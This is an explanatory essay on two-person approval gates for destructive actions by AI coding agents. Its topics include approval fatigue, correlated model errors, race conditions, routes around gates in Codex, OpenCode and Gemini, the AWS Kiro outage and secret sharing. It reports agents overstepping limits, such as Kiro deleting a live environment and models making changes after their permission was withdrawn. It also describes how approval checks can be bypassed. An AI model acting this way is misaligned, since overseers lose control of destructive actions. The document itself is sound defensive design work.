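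Checks also fail under pressure. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught when they double-checked, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error.

The evidence for double-checking comes mainly from experiments that control how people do it. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, cites a 2018 randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues in which two nurses were better than one at noticing a wrong vial. They were also better at noticing a dose miscalculated for the patient's weight, but by a smaller margin. This fits the idea that a second person helps least with the hard cases, although one experiment with two kinds of error isn't enough to settle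 it.

The second approver's task may matter as much as who they are. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, describes a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. For billing-archive, the equivalent would be to ask Tomas to look up when a program last read the database, in a system that the agent can't write to, and enter the date himself. This would take longer than pressing "approve", but he couldn't do it by copying Ines.

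### Approving almost everything

Someone supervising a coding agent may see hundreds of approval prompts a day, most of them for harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The largest published figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's own coding agent. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Each tester worked through a coding session in which one prompt had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

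Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, which gave them less reason to be careful. But even if engineers working on their own systems caught dangerous commands at three times the rate, they would still miss most of them.

A gate on deleting databases should do better because it sends few requests. Anthropic's data partly support this. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. This is a good reason to keep the list of gated actions short.

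### Language models that make the same mistakes

A company might prefer a language model as the second approver because people are slow and get tired. But models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions, measuring how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Related models did so most of the time. But two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly known connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing both reviewers with better ones may leave them less independent.

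Newer evidence from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) supports this. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap probably arose because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

These figures need some care when applied to a gate, because an approver only says yes or no. Any two reviewers who approve a bad request have therefore made the same mistake. The useful measure is how often they fail on the same requests, which the share of identical wrong answers doesn't show. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. All four models in the comparison, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were wrong on six of 46 hard science questions. The sample is tiny, though, and the tendency to choose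 the same wrong answer was not statistically significant.

More encouragingly, at least one of the 15 models in the Colombian test was right on 98.4% of the questions. If only one model is right, it loses a majority vote. A gate can avoid this by letting any reviewer stop a request, but it will then refuse more harmless requests because any of the 15 reviewers can object.

Models can also share errors because they read the same text. The 15-model approver experiment found that no model can catch a deception that the request doesn't reveal. Two copies of one model that read the same text from the agent are the weakest pair of approvers, because they share both their training and their source of information.

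### Can an AI be the second approver?

The argument for accepting a model as a second approver is that it can answer in seconds at any hour, while an engineer may be on a plane, and that it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated classifier judged the same dangerous commands as the testers and blocked 89% of them, however long the session had lasted.

Based on Anthropic's figures, requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Both missed 110, compared with about 100 if their mistakes had been independent. The testers therefore added little mainly because they caught so few commands, not because their mistakes were correlated with the classifier's. More attentive people would add more, and Anthropic still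 recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A model is a less consistent approver than it might seem, even though it doesn't tire. For *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Qishuai Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked each of them to judge 150 cases five times. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, even at the setting that should minimise randomness. A model may therefore refuse a request and then approve an identical one. An agent that can resubmit a refused request has a good chance of getting it approved, so a refusal should be final for that request.

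The models in Jing's test also let most of the disguised dangerous commands through. Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56, and GPT-6 Astra all 59. These counts reflect self-approval as much as the models' judgement, because Jing assumed that an agent working alone would grant its own request for confirmation, and so counted the command as executed. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls. If those requests had gone to Ines, she could have refused some of the dangerous commands.

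Jing's alternative takes the decision away from the model. One program drafts the action, a second checks it against fixed rules, a third runs it, and a fourth later reviews the log. Of 117 disguised dangerous commands, 98.3% succeeded with no controls and 30.8% with this division of duties. Adding a sandbox, which limits the files that the agent can change, reduced this to 7.7%. The system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), all because the sandbox's limits didn't match the rules.

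A large part of the protection came from restricting what an approved command could reach. The 7.7% was based on a model of the sandbox, but the real sandbox gave a similar result, with 5 of 66 commands taking effect. One of them deleted a decoy file on a separate disk, where the sandbox didn't block deletions. Jing didn't test collusion between agents, so the results can't show whether the division would hold if agents approved each other's commands.

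The tests also exposed four faults that Jing had not found by reviewing the design. In an early version, someone could change a file after approval and it would still run. A later version sometimes accepted an approval that had already been used. The log lost about 10% of the records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31% when eight did. Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns. Until then, an investigator checking who had approved an action might have found no record of it.

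For billing-archive, the safest role for an AI reviewer is as an extra check that can refuse a deletion but can't supply one of the two approvals. The gate would still need two people, so a compromised or mistaken model could delay a deletion but not authorise one. Deletions are rare enough that false refusals would be tolerable. The remaining risk is that Ines and Tomas read less carefully because they know the model has already passed the request. Article 14 of the AI Act calls this automation bias, and requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of it. Running the model's check after both engineers have voted can reduce this risk, because neither will know its result when they vote.

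## What "simultaneous" approval means

The gate requires only that the approvals be valid at the same time. When Ines approves the deletion of billing-archive at ten o'clock and Tomas approves it at eleven, the gate counts a quorum because both approvals are valid at eleven. A designer who asked for "simultaneous" approval might accept this, or might have wanted the engineers to press their buttons at the same moment. The word "simultaneous" also describes two problems. One person or program can produce two approvals at once, and the gate's software can process one event, such as an approval, while it is still handling another, such as a withdrawal.

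### Two keys, twelve feet apart

The best-known rule that two people must act at the same moment comes from the launch centres of the US Minuteman nuclear missile. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how the two officers in each underground centre checked that the launch order was genuine, took one key each from a safe, and turned the keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart so that one officer couldn't turn both. The launch also needed a vote from another launch centre or an aircraft.

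Timing is evidence of two people here only because of the distance. Suppose two controls are a distance d apart, and v is the fastest that one person can get from one to the other. If the controls move at times t₁ and t₂, two people must have been involved whenever

$$
|t_1 - t_2| < \frac{d}{v}
$$

The International Social Security Association's *Two-hand controls* (2020) assumes that machine operators' hands move at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, covering 12 feet takes about 2.3 seconds. Two key turns half a second apart would therefore need two officers, even if an officer could move three times as fast. If the distance d is zero, no gap is short enough to rule out a single person.

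The Air Force's newer console, installed in the 1990s, seats the officers side by side instead of apart, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. The crew must operate a launch switch and three other switches at the same time, which takes four hands. This produces only one vote. A launch takes two votes from two separate crews, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*.

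Keeping two alert people in a room around the clock was also hard. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that crews had long slept on duty before the Air Force permitted it in 1977. To compensate, the Air Force removed the missiles' unlock code from the launch centre, so a crew could get the code only as part of a launch order. Before then, according to Blair, the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it, though the Air Force has denied this to Congress.

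The keys can't prevent a launch that bypasses them. The computer scientist Blaze toured an older Titan II missile site and judged in *Notes from the No Lone Zone* that the security of its two keys "may be largely symbolic", because they would not have done much to stop someone alone in the control centre. The site depended more on its rule that nobody could be there alone.

### Two hands on a press

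A factory press with a two-hand control moves only while the operator holds down two buttons, which keeps both hands out of danger. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2002), the first edition of the standard ISO 13851, calls this "simultaneous" if the operator holds both buttons during the same period, even if they pushed one well before the other. It reserves "synchronous" for pushes that begin within half a second of each other. All three types of device it covers must meet the looser rule, but only one must also meet the half-second limit.

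The limit prevents the common shortcut of wedging one button down. Pressing the other button then does nothing, because the two presses began too far apart, and the operator has to release both and start again. But one hand can press two neighbouring buttons within half a second, so the layout has to prevent that. The second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2019), has separate requirements to prevent operation with one hand, with a hand and elbow, and with a hand and another part of the body, along with a measurement test.

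OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* explains that when several people work at one press, US rules require a separate pair of controls for each person. The press moves only while all of them are holding their controls. The 2002 standard applies the half-second limit within each pair, to check one person's two hands, but not between pairs. It relies on the separate controls to make sure that everyone takes part.

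A press also stops when anyone lets go of the controls. A gate could do the same for slow actions, such as deleting thousands of files, by checking between batches that neither approval has been withdrawn. The check would add almost no protection for an action that finishes in a second.

### What 200 milliseconds proves

Suppose the gate's log shows approvals from Ines and Tomas 200 milliseconds apart. One program with access to both accounts could have sent them, so the timing doesn't prove that two people were involved, as it would if they had to turn physical keys 12 feet apart at the same time. The cause may also be innocent. The engineers may have been on a call and approved together, or a network fault may have held up two earlier approvals and delivered them at once.

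Without a call or a network fault, two approvals within 200 milliseconds of each other are evidence that they didn't come from two people. If each engineer answers at a random time within an hour of the request, the chance of a gap that short is about 1 in 9,000. Suppose that one quorum in a thousand comes from a single program that sends both approvals immediately. The chance that a program was responsible for a gap that short is then about 90%. These numbers are invented, and the chance would be much lower for a team that often approves on calls. A sensible response is to hold the action and ask both engineers about their approvals, as a tester would when checking for shared credentials.

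A long gap between approvals also doesn't prove that two people gave them, since a program can wait. The delay between showing the request and receiving each approval is more useful. If Tomas's approval arrives 200 milliseconds after the request first appears on his phone, he hasn't read it.

### When the gate handles two events at once

A *race* is a fault in which the result depends on which of two overlapping processes acts first. Suppose Ines notices at eleven that a program has started reading billing-archive, and withdraws her approval just as Tomas gives his. One process in the gate counts two approvals and prepares to run the deletion. Before the deletion runs, another process records the withdrawal and confirms it to Ines. The first process then relies on its old count and deletes the database, although only Tomas's approval is still valid.

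*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports a similar failure in simulated customer-service tasks, in which an agent's permission was withdrawn immediately before its first change to a record. Four of the five models tested made unauthorised changes in all three runs, and the fifth did so in one. None did when a check was added at the moment of execution. The benchmark's own scoring measured only task completion, so the four models received full marks despite their unauthorised changes.

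The remedy is an *atomic* step, one that no other process can act partway through, in which the gate checks that the quorum still stands and marks the approvals as used. If Ines withdraws her approval before this step, the gate refuses the deletion; if she withdraws it afterward, the gate tells her she is too late. What she can still save then depends on how far the deletion has gone, and once billing-archive is gone, she needs a backup. Similarly, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that withdrawing access can block future reads but can't recall information that someone has already received.

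The request can also change between the two approvals. The rule that both engineers must sign the same digest already covers this, as would a version number on the request, recorded with each vote. Neither helps if the command stays the same but the database changes. In an experiment in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one agent session asked to overwrite a file, and another session updated the file while the first was waiting for approval. After the approval, the software checked who was asking, which file they meant and whether the permission was current, but not the file's version, so it overwrote the newer contents.

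The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) freezes a request by saving a snapshot of the command and its risk assessment until someone approves it. This keeps the command from changing, but the risk assessment can still go out of date. Security researchers call the underlying problem *time of check to time of use*. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce it by rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and combining tools, which lowered the share of agent runs with the flaw only from 12% to 8%.

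A stronger remedy is to give the target a version number too and have the database check it as part of the deletion. Otherwise, the database can still change between the gate reading the version and sending the command. The designer also has to decide which changes count. On a busy database, a version that changed with every write would cancel every approval. The engineers who approved deleting billing-archive relied on no program having read it for months, so a new read should cancel their approvals.

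In the third race, one set of approvals leads to two executions. The agent sends the approved request, loses its connection and sends it again. Two copies of the gate's software each find a valid quorum, and each runs the deletion. The second run is usually harmless because the database is already gone. But if the engineers have restored it from a backup, a late retry deletes it again.

The atomic step prevents this as well, because only one copy of the software can mark the approvals as used. The gate marks them before the deletion so that it fails closed: if it crashes in between, nothing has been deleted, though Ines and Tomas have the annoyance of approving again. Giving each execution its own identifier also lets the database recognise a repeat, but it may suppress the repeat without reporting whether the original finished, in which case someone has to check.

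In an audit, Kodathala and colleagues found five agent runtimes that could run an approved action twice after returning to an earlier saved state. They also removed the step that prevents repeated execution from the formal model of their gateway. The model then allowed an action to run more than once, but each approval still covered only the exact action. So a gate can pass every test of whether approvals are bound to exact actions and still run an action twice.

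An expiry time limits the damage from changes that nobody thought to track, and from retries that arrive days late. The complete atomic step is

$$
\text{if } s=\text{open}\ \wedge\ v=v_{\text{now}}\ \wedge\ t<t_{\text{exp}}\ \wedge\ |A|\ge k,\ \text{ then } s:=\text{used}
$$

where s is the status of the request, v is the version of the request and target that the approvers saw, and v_now is the current version. The time t comes from the gate's own clock, t_exp is the expiry time, and A is the set of authorised people whose approvals still stand. If any part is false, nothing runs.

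### Why repeated trials miss these faults

Suppose the gate takes five steps to handle Tomas's approval: it receives the vote, checks the signature, records the vote, counts the approvals and starts the deletion. It also takes five steps to handle Ines's withdrawal: it receives the message, checks the signature, finds her approval, marks it withdrawn and confirms this to her. Each process keeps its own steps in order, but the two can mix in

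$$
\binom{10}{5} = \frac{10!}{5!\,5!} = 252
$$

ways. A third process of five steps raises the number to 15!/(5!)³, or 756,756.

In a gate without the atomic step, 70 of the 252 orders are bad, because the withdrawal takes effect after the count but before the deletion starts. The orders are not equally likely in real use. If counting and starting the deletion are 5 milliseconds apart, and the withdrawal arrives at a random time in the hour, the chance of a bad order is about 1 in 720,000, so a thousand trials would almost certainly miss the fault. A tester who sends the withdrawal, waits for the confirmation and then sends the approval will never see it, because the two processes don't overlap.

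Faults like this can appear when people start working faster, as on the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that failed when operators edited their entries quickly. They are also hard to investigate, because the steps usually run in a harmless order on a second attempt.

In *controlled concurrency testing*, the test software controls the order of steps. It pauses every process, lets one take a step, and then chooses which goes next. If it picked at random from the 252 orders, ten runs would have about a 96% chance of including a bad one. It can also save the order that caused a failure and replay it, which makes the fault much easier to fix.

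In *Fray*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) present a tool that does this for programs written in Java and related languages. They call the usual practice of running the same test many times "neither effective nor reproducible". They ran the tool on 2,664 existing tests from three mature, widely used software projects and found 18 real faults, which could make 371 of the tests fail under particular orders. The tests already checked for the right things, but their usual runs rarely or never hit the orders that exposed the faults.

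*Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) reports that, for large programs, choosing orders at random tends to work better than going through them systematically. Some random methods also guarantee a minimum chance of finding certain kinds of fault. In *REINS* (2026), an AI agent helps choose the order by studying the program, guessing where a race might be and steering the test towards it. It found six previously unknown faults in real projects, and developers have confirmed three of them.

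These tools are easiest to use on a single program, but a gate may involve phones, several servers and a database. A simpler method is to add pause points to a test copy of the gate. The tester pauses the copy just after it counts the approvals for a harmless deletion, withdraws one approval, and lets the copy continue. The gate passes if it refuses the deletion, or if it had already used the approvals and so rejects the withdrawal as too late. Similar tests can change the target, send the request twice or let an approval expire during the pause. The live gate should not contain pause points, because they could create new ways to interfere with it. These tests don't cover every possible order of events, which would require an exhaustive search of the gate's possible states.

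### How long an approval should last

A short approval window leaves less time for circumstances to change, but also less time to get a quorum. Suppose each engineer's response time is exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour, and there is a 1% chance per day that some program starts using billing-archive.

| Window | Chance that two of three answer | Chance that the database comes into use |
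|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13% | 0.01% |
| 4 hours | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 days | Almost 100% | 3% |

On these assumptions, a four-hour window is much better than a 15-minute one, and a three-day window adds risk for almost no benefit. A busier database would need a shorter window or a reliable version check.

The table leaves out how a deadline affects the people who have to meet it. Missile crews are an extreme case. The National Park Service puts their whole task at under five minutes, and Blaze describes Titan II crews who had drilled until the procedure was a reflex, with no time to stop and think. That suited their job, which was to carry out a genuine order quickly. Ines and Tomas, however, have to decide whether a request is wise. If the gate made them approve at the same moment, they would probably arrange a call, and Tomas would hear Ines's opinion before he had read the request.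 The rule would make their judgements less independent without proving that two people had approved.

A designer can avoid much of this conflict by using separate time limits for people and software. The engineers could have a day to vote, because rushing them is most harmful while they are reading. Once there is a quorum, the gate could notify all three engineers, wait ten minutes, check the version of the database and then either run the deletion or cancel it. By then, Ines's approval might be almost a day old, but the notice would give her a chance to withdraw it and Ruth a chance to object. Waiting ten more minutes to delete a database that no program has read for months does almost no harm.

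## Routes that avoid the gate

An approval gate controls an outcome only if every route to that outcome passes through it, a requirement called complete mediation. A nightly clean-up program that deletes idle databases could delete billing-archive without sending the gate a request. This could happen even if the company binds every approval to one exact command, confirms that Ines and Tomas are different people, and counts their votes in an atomic step.

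The outcome to prevent is data loss, and "delete database" is only one of the commands that can cause it. An agent could also empty the tables one at a time, and no single step would look like deleting a database. A designer who starts from a list of dangerous commands will probably miss some, so it is safer to start from the outcome and list the ways an agent could cause it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) applies complete mediation to agents by requiring a check on each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start. The paper argues that agents make complete mediation harder because four parties may be involved: the user who asked for the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that carries out the request. This can produce a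 *confused deputy*, an intermediary that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to delete databases could ask a maintenance program that is, and the request would reach the database with a valid credential. The paper reviews 89 sources and still lists enforcement at the moment of action as one of two main unsolved problems.

### The smallest group that can act

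To find out whether a gate really guards an outcome, a designer can ask which groups of people and programs could bring that outcome about. A *minimal coalition* is a group that can do it together and could not if any member were removed. *AuthorityLens* illustrates this with three versions of a bank that wants to compensate a client:

- In the first, the case handler has no access to payments. Nobody can pay the client, so there is no coalition.
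- In the second, the case handler can pay directly. The only minimal coalition is {case handler}.
- In the third, the case handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve one. The only minimal coalition is {case handler, reviewer}.

Suppose the third bank adds a second required reviewer and its approval screen works, but the bank forgets an old upload page that still lets the case handler send payments. The case handler can act alone again. The group of three is no longer minimal, because it would still succeed without the reviewers, so {case handler} is the only minimal coalition left.

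A k-of-n gate should therefore pass this test: no minimal coalition for a gated outcome may contain fewer than k approvers. In symbols,

$$
\forall q\ \ \forall S \in \mathcal{M}_q(x):\ |S \cap A| \ge k
$$

where x is the outcome, q is a state the system can be in, M_q(x) is the set of minimal coalitions in that state, and A is the set of authorised approvers. Checking the minimal coalitions is enough, because any larger group that can act contains one of them. The test covers every state because a route that is open for ten minutes during an upgrade is still a route.

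For billing-archive, the coalitions should be the agent with Ines and Tomas, the agent with Ines and Ruth, and the agent with Tomas and Ruth. Each has three members, two of whom are human approvers. A coalition of an agent, a second agent and a reviewing model also has three members but no human approvers, so the number of members is not enough to tell how many human approvers a coalition has.

Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for the gate condition. Suppose Ines has the database password and Tomas controls the only network where it works. Together they could delete billing-archive without a request. Their coalition contains two approvers, so it passes the test, but neither would have seen an approval card and the gate would have no record of the deletion.

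### What three coding agents allow

*AuthorityLens*, published in September 2026, measures coalitions in real products. The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. They examined 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They read the source code and ran experiments with made-up data to work out whether each configuration allowed each outcome and how many parties had to take part.

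| Configuration | Outcomes possible | Outcomes that need the user | Parties needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 279 | 1.467 |
| Codex, model approves | 597 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, building | 537 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, planning | 537 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, default | 552 | 473 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, fewest prompts, with model review | 552 | 7 | 1.993 |

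In both of Codex's approval modes, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes needed two parties. Under full access, none did. Full access added only two possible outcomes, and its main effect was to let the agent reach those 279 on its own.

The two approval modes have the same average, but the second party is a person in one and a language model in the other. The average is even more misleading for Gemini. With the fewest prompts and a reviewing model, Gemini needs more parties on average than it does by default, but the number of outcomes that need the user falls from 473 to 7. A company that chose its configuration by the last column would have almost no human approval.

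None of these products would pass the test for a 2-of-3 gate, because the user is the only human party in each. A company therefore can't create a two-person gate by switching on a coding agent's strictest approval mode. The products' makers didn't design them for that purpose, and many of the 599 outcomes don't warrant two approvals.

OpenCode's planning mode shows why the test has to cover outcomes. The mode stops the main agent from editing files in the usual way, but other ways of changing files stayed open, and the same 537 outcomes remained available to one party acting alone. Gemini's planning mode removed the agent's general ability to run commands, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76. Both products call the mode "Plan", so a tester can't judge a restriction by its name.

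The researchers also found gaps in approval checks that inspect each command as it arrives. In Codex and OpenCode, some routes avoided the check and reached a result that should have needed approval. Codex also had a sandbox that limited what a running command could touch, and where it blocked the deletion, the agent still needed a second party. OpenCode had no such barrier, so the agent could act alone. The researchers reported the gaps privately to both developers and left the complete steps out of the paper.

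If the researchers missed a route around the gate, the true number of parties needed could be lower than they reported, but not higher. A finding that one party is enough is therefore firm, because they found a route that works, but a finding that two are needed could change if someone finds a route that needs only one. The results apply only to the versions tested, and they show which routes are possible, not how often they are used.

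### Why more agents don't mean more approvals

A company might hope that dividing work among several agents makes it harder for any one of them to do damage. That works only if each agent needs the others' consent to act. *AuthorityLens* measures this with a score for each party p:

$$
a(p) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \frac{1}{d(p,x)}
$$

X is the list of outcomes, and d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome x that includes p. A party scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if it needs one other party, and 0 if it can't help. When Codex asks the user for approval, its agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so the agent's score is (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764.

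When that agent creates helpers with the same permissions, each helper also scores 0.764, and the original agent's score doesn't change. In OpenCode, even a helper meant for exploring code could bring about all 537 outcomes by itself. By contrast, adding a required reviewer to Gemini's mode with the fewest prompts cut the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468, because the agent then needed the reviewer for nearly every outcome.

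If the agent that proposed deleting billing-archive had permission to delete it and created three helpers with the same permission, any of the four could delete the database alone, without approval. The company would then have to guard against four single-agent coalitions instead of one.

A reviewer added as a check can also create a route around the gate. The model that approves requests in Codex could cause 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself. An AI reviewer on a database gate should therefore have permission only to read the request and refuse it.

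### Thirteen hours at AWS

In December 2025, part of AWS went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours (retold in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but these engineers didn't need it.

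Amazon rejected this account. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in this explanation. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents.

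The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about whether to blame AI, but their accounts of the permissions are compatible. The Financial Times called the problem a missing approval and Amazon called it a misconfigured role, but in both accounts there was a route to the outcome that didn't require a second person. If a role lets one engineer's tool delete a live environment, the minimal coalition contains at most that engineer and the tool.

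CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also quotes Amazon as saying that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". If so, an approval step inside Kiro would not have been enough, because an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but only from one person, and users can change which actions require it.

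A test of the normal approval process would probably have missed the problem. The tester would have submitted a change without a second approval, and the process would have refused it. A better check would have been to list every role that could delete the environment, then use each one to try to delete a test copy without an approval.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. Approving access is also weaker than approving an action, because one approval covers everything the engineer's agent does during the session.

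### Putting the gate at the resource

A designer can put the check in the agent's instructions, in the software that runs the agent, or at the resource, here the database. A rule in the instructions works only if the agent follows it. A check in the software covers every call that goes through it, but not calls from an administrator, a clean-up program or another agent. A check at the database covers all of these calls, because the database carries out every deletion.

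The most practical way to stop an agent from avoiding the gate is to give it no credential that can delete data. The database accepts deletion commands from only one account, and only the gate can use that account. The agent can still read the data, propose deletions and even run the delete command, but the database rejects the command. How the agent words a command or which tool it uses then matters much less, because the database decides based on the credential sent with the command.

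Some gates give the requester a temporary credential after approval. This is safe only if the credential works for the approved command and nothing else. If two people approve one deletion and the credential allows deletions for 15 minutes, the requester can make any number of deletions in that time. A simpler design has the gate run the approved command itself, as Kodathala and colleagues' gateway does.

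A tester can check for routes around the gate by creating a decoy database with the same access rules as the real one, then using the agent's actual credentials to try to delete the decoy without going through the gate. The deletion should fail. If it succeeds, the gate covers only the agent's usual route.

### Listing the routes

Taking the credential away from the agent doesn't take it away from everyone else. To find the other routes, the company needs a *route inventory*, a list of every way to reach the gated outcome, with the smallest group that could use each one. An inventory for billing-archive might begin like this:

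| Route | Smallest group that can use it | Approvers in the group | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request through the gate | The agent and two engineers | 2 | None needed |
| Database administrator's account | One administrator | 0 | Remove the right to delete |
| Removal of the underlying storage | One infrastructure engineer | 0 | Gate this action too |
| Clean-up of idle databases | The clean-up program | 0 | Make it submit a request |
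| Change to the gate's own software | One developer | 0 | Require two approvals for each release |
| Emergency override | The engineer on call | 1 at most | Limit what it can do |

Five of the six routes fail the test for a 2-of-3 gate, even though the gate works correctly. A company with a long history of manual administration will probably get similar results from its first inventory, because its administrators needed those permissions before the gate existed.

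The inventory is more reliable if it starts at the database and works outwards. The agent's developers can list only the deletion tools they know about, while the database's permission records also show accounts they may have missed, such as one belonging to an administrator who left two years ago. For each account that can delete data, the designer then has to find out who can use it, who can reset its password, and who can grant the same permission to someone else. Anyone who can grant themselves permission to delete should count as already having it.

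The list also depends on how the outcome is defined. If the outcome is permanent loss of the data, someone has to destroy the backup as well as the live database. Keeping the backup in an account that no database administrator can reach adds another person to most of the coalitions in the table. That person isn't an approver, so the gate still fails the test, but no administrator can destroy the data alone. This often takes less work than closing every route, and it also helps against mistakes.

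The company should record how each route was closed and how a tester can confirm that it is still closed, since permissions change between tests. The hardest part is knowing that the list of routes is complete, because trying the known routes can't reveal an unknown one. Proving that no other route exists takes different methods.

### Splitting a key

When only the gate can delete the billing-archive database, attackers have a reason to target the gate, because anyone who controls the machine that holds its credential can delete the database alone. *Secret sharing*, which Adi Shamir described in 1979, splits the credential so that no single machine or person has all of it.

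Suppose the credential is the number 5. (A real one would have nearly 80 digits.) To split it three ways so that any two shares are enough, the company picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at 5:

$$
f(x) = 5 + 3x \pmod{17}
$$

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Ines gets f(1) = 8, Tomas gets f(2) = 11 and Ruth gets f(3) = 14. The company then destroys its own copies of the secret and the slope.

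Any two points determine a line. Ines and Tomas see that their values rise by 3 in one step, so they subtract 3 from Ines's 8 and get the secret, 5. Ines and Ruth see a rise of 6 in two steps, which gives the same slope and the same secret. Ines alone learns nothing, because each of the 17 possible secrets fits her share with a different slope, and every slope was equally likely. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 8, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 7, and so on. For a rule that needs k shares, the company replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

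The weakness is that Ines and Tomas have to combine their shares on some computer to use the secret, and whoever controls that computer then has the whole credential. The number 5 isn't limited to deleting billing-archive, so whoever has it can use it to delete billing tomorrow without either engineer's approval.

*Threshold signatures* avoid this by never putting the key back together. Each holder uses their share to produce a partial signature on one particular message, and the partial signatures combine into a complete one. The same small numbers show how. Suppose the digest of the approved deletion is 4, and signing means multiplying by the key, modulo 17:

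- Ines computes 4 × 8 = 32, which leaves 15.
- Tomas computes 4 × 11 = 44, which leaves 10.
- Anyone can combine the two as 2 × 15 − 10 = 20, which leaves 3.

Signing with the whole key would give 4 × 5 = 20, which also leaves a remainder of 3. The combination works because 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, so the formula that recovers the key from two shares also produces the signature from two partial signatures, without anyone having to recover the key. In this toy version, an observer could divide 15 by 4 and learn Ines's share. Real schemes, such as BLS, replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse.

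If the database accepts a deletion only with a valid signature on that exact command, even someone who controls the gate's machine can't delete anything without two of the three key shares. But the finished signature usually doesn't show which two holders took part, so the company needs a separate record of who approved. When a database or wallet can check several signatures itself, two ordinary signatures may be simpler and easier to audit.

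### Many signers, one source of instructions

A threshold signature guarantees only that k shares were used to sign. A share can belong to a program that signs whatever it receives, so fewer than k people may have made a decision.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 shows how much such routes can matter. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted the next day, put the total impact at about $6.3 billion. The company's initial investigation suggested that an attacker had used an engineer's compromised laptop to reach an internal service and submit unauthorised withdrawals. It found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. According to Binance's later report, as described in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers prepared for five months, during which they used one of Binance's own AI tools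 to help take over the systems of two wallet developers. They then used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transactions.

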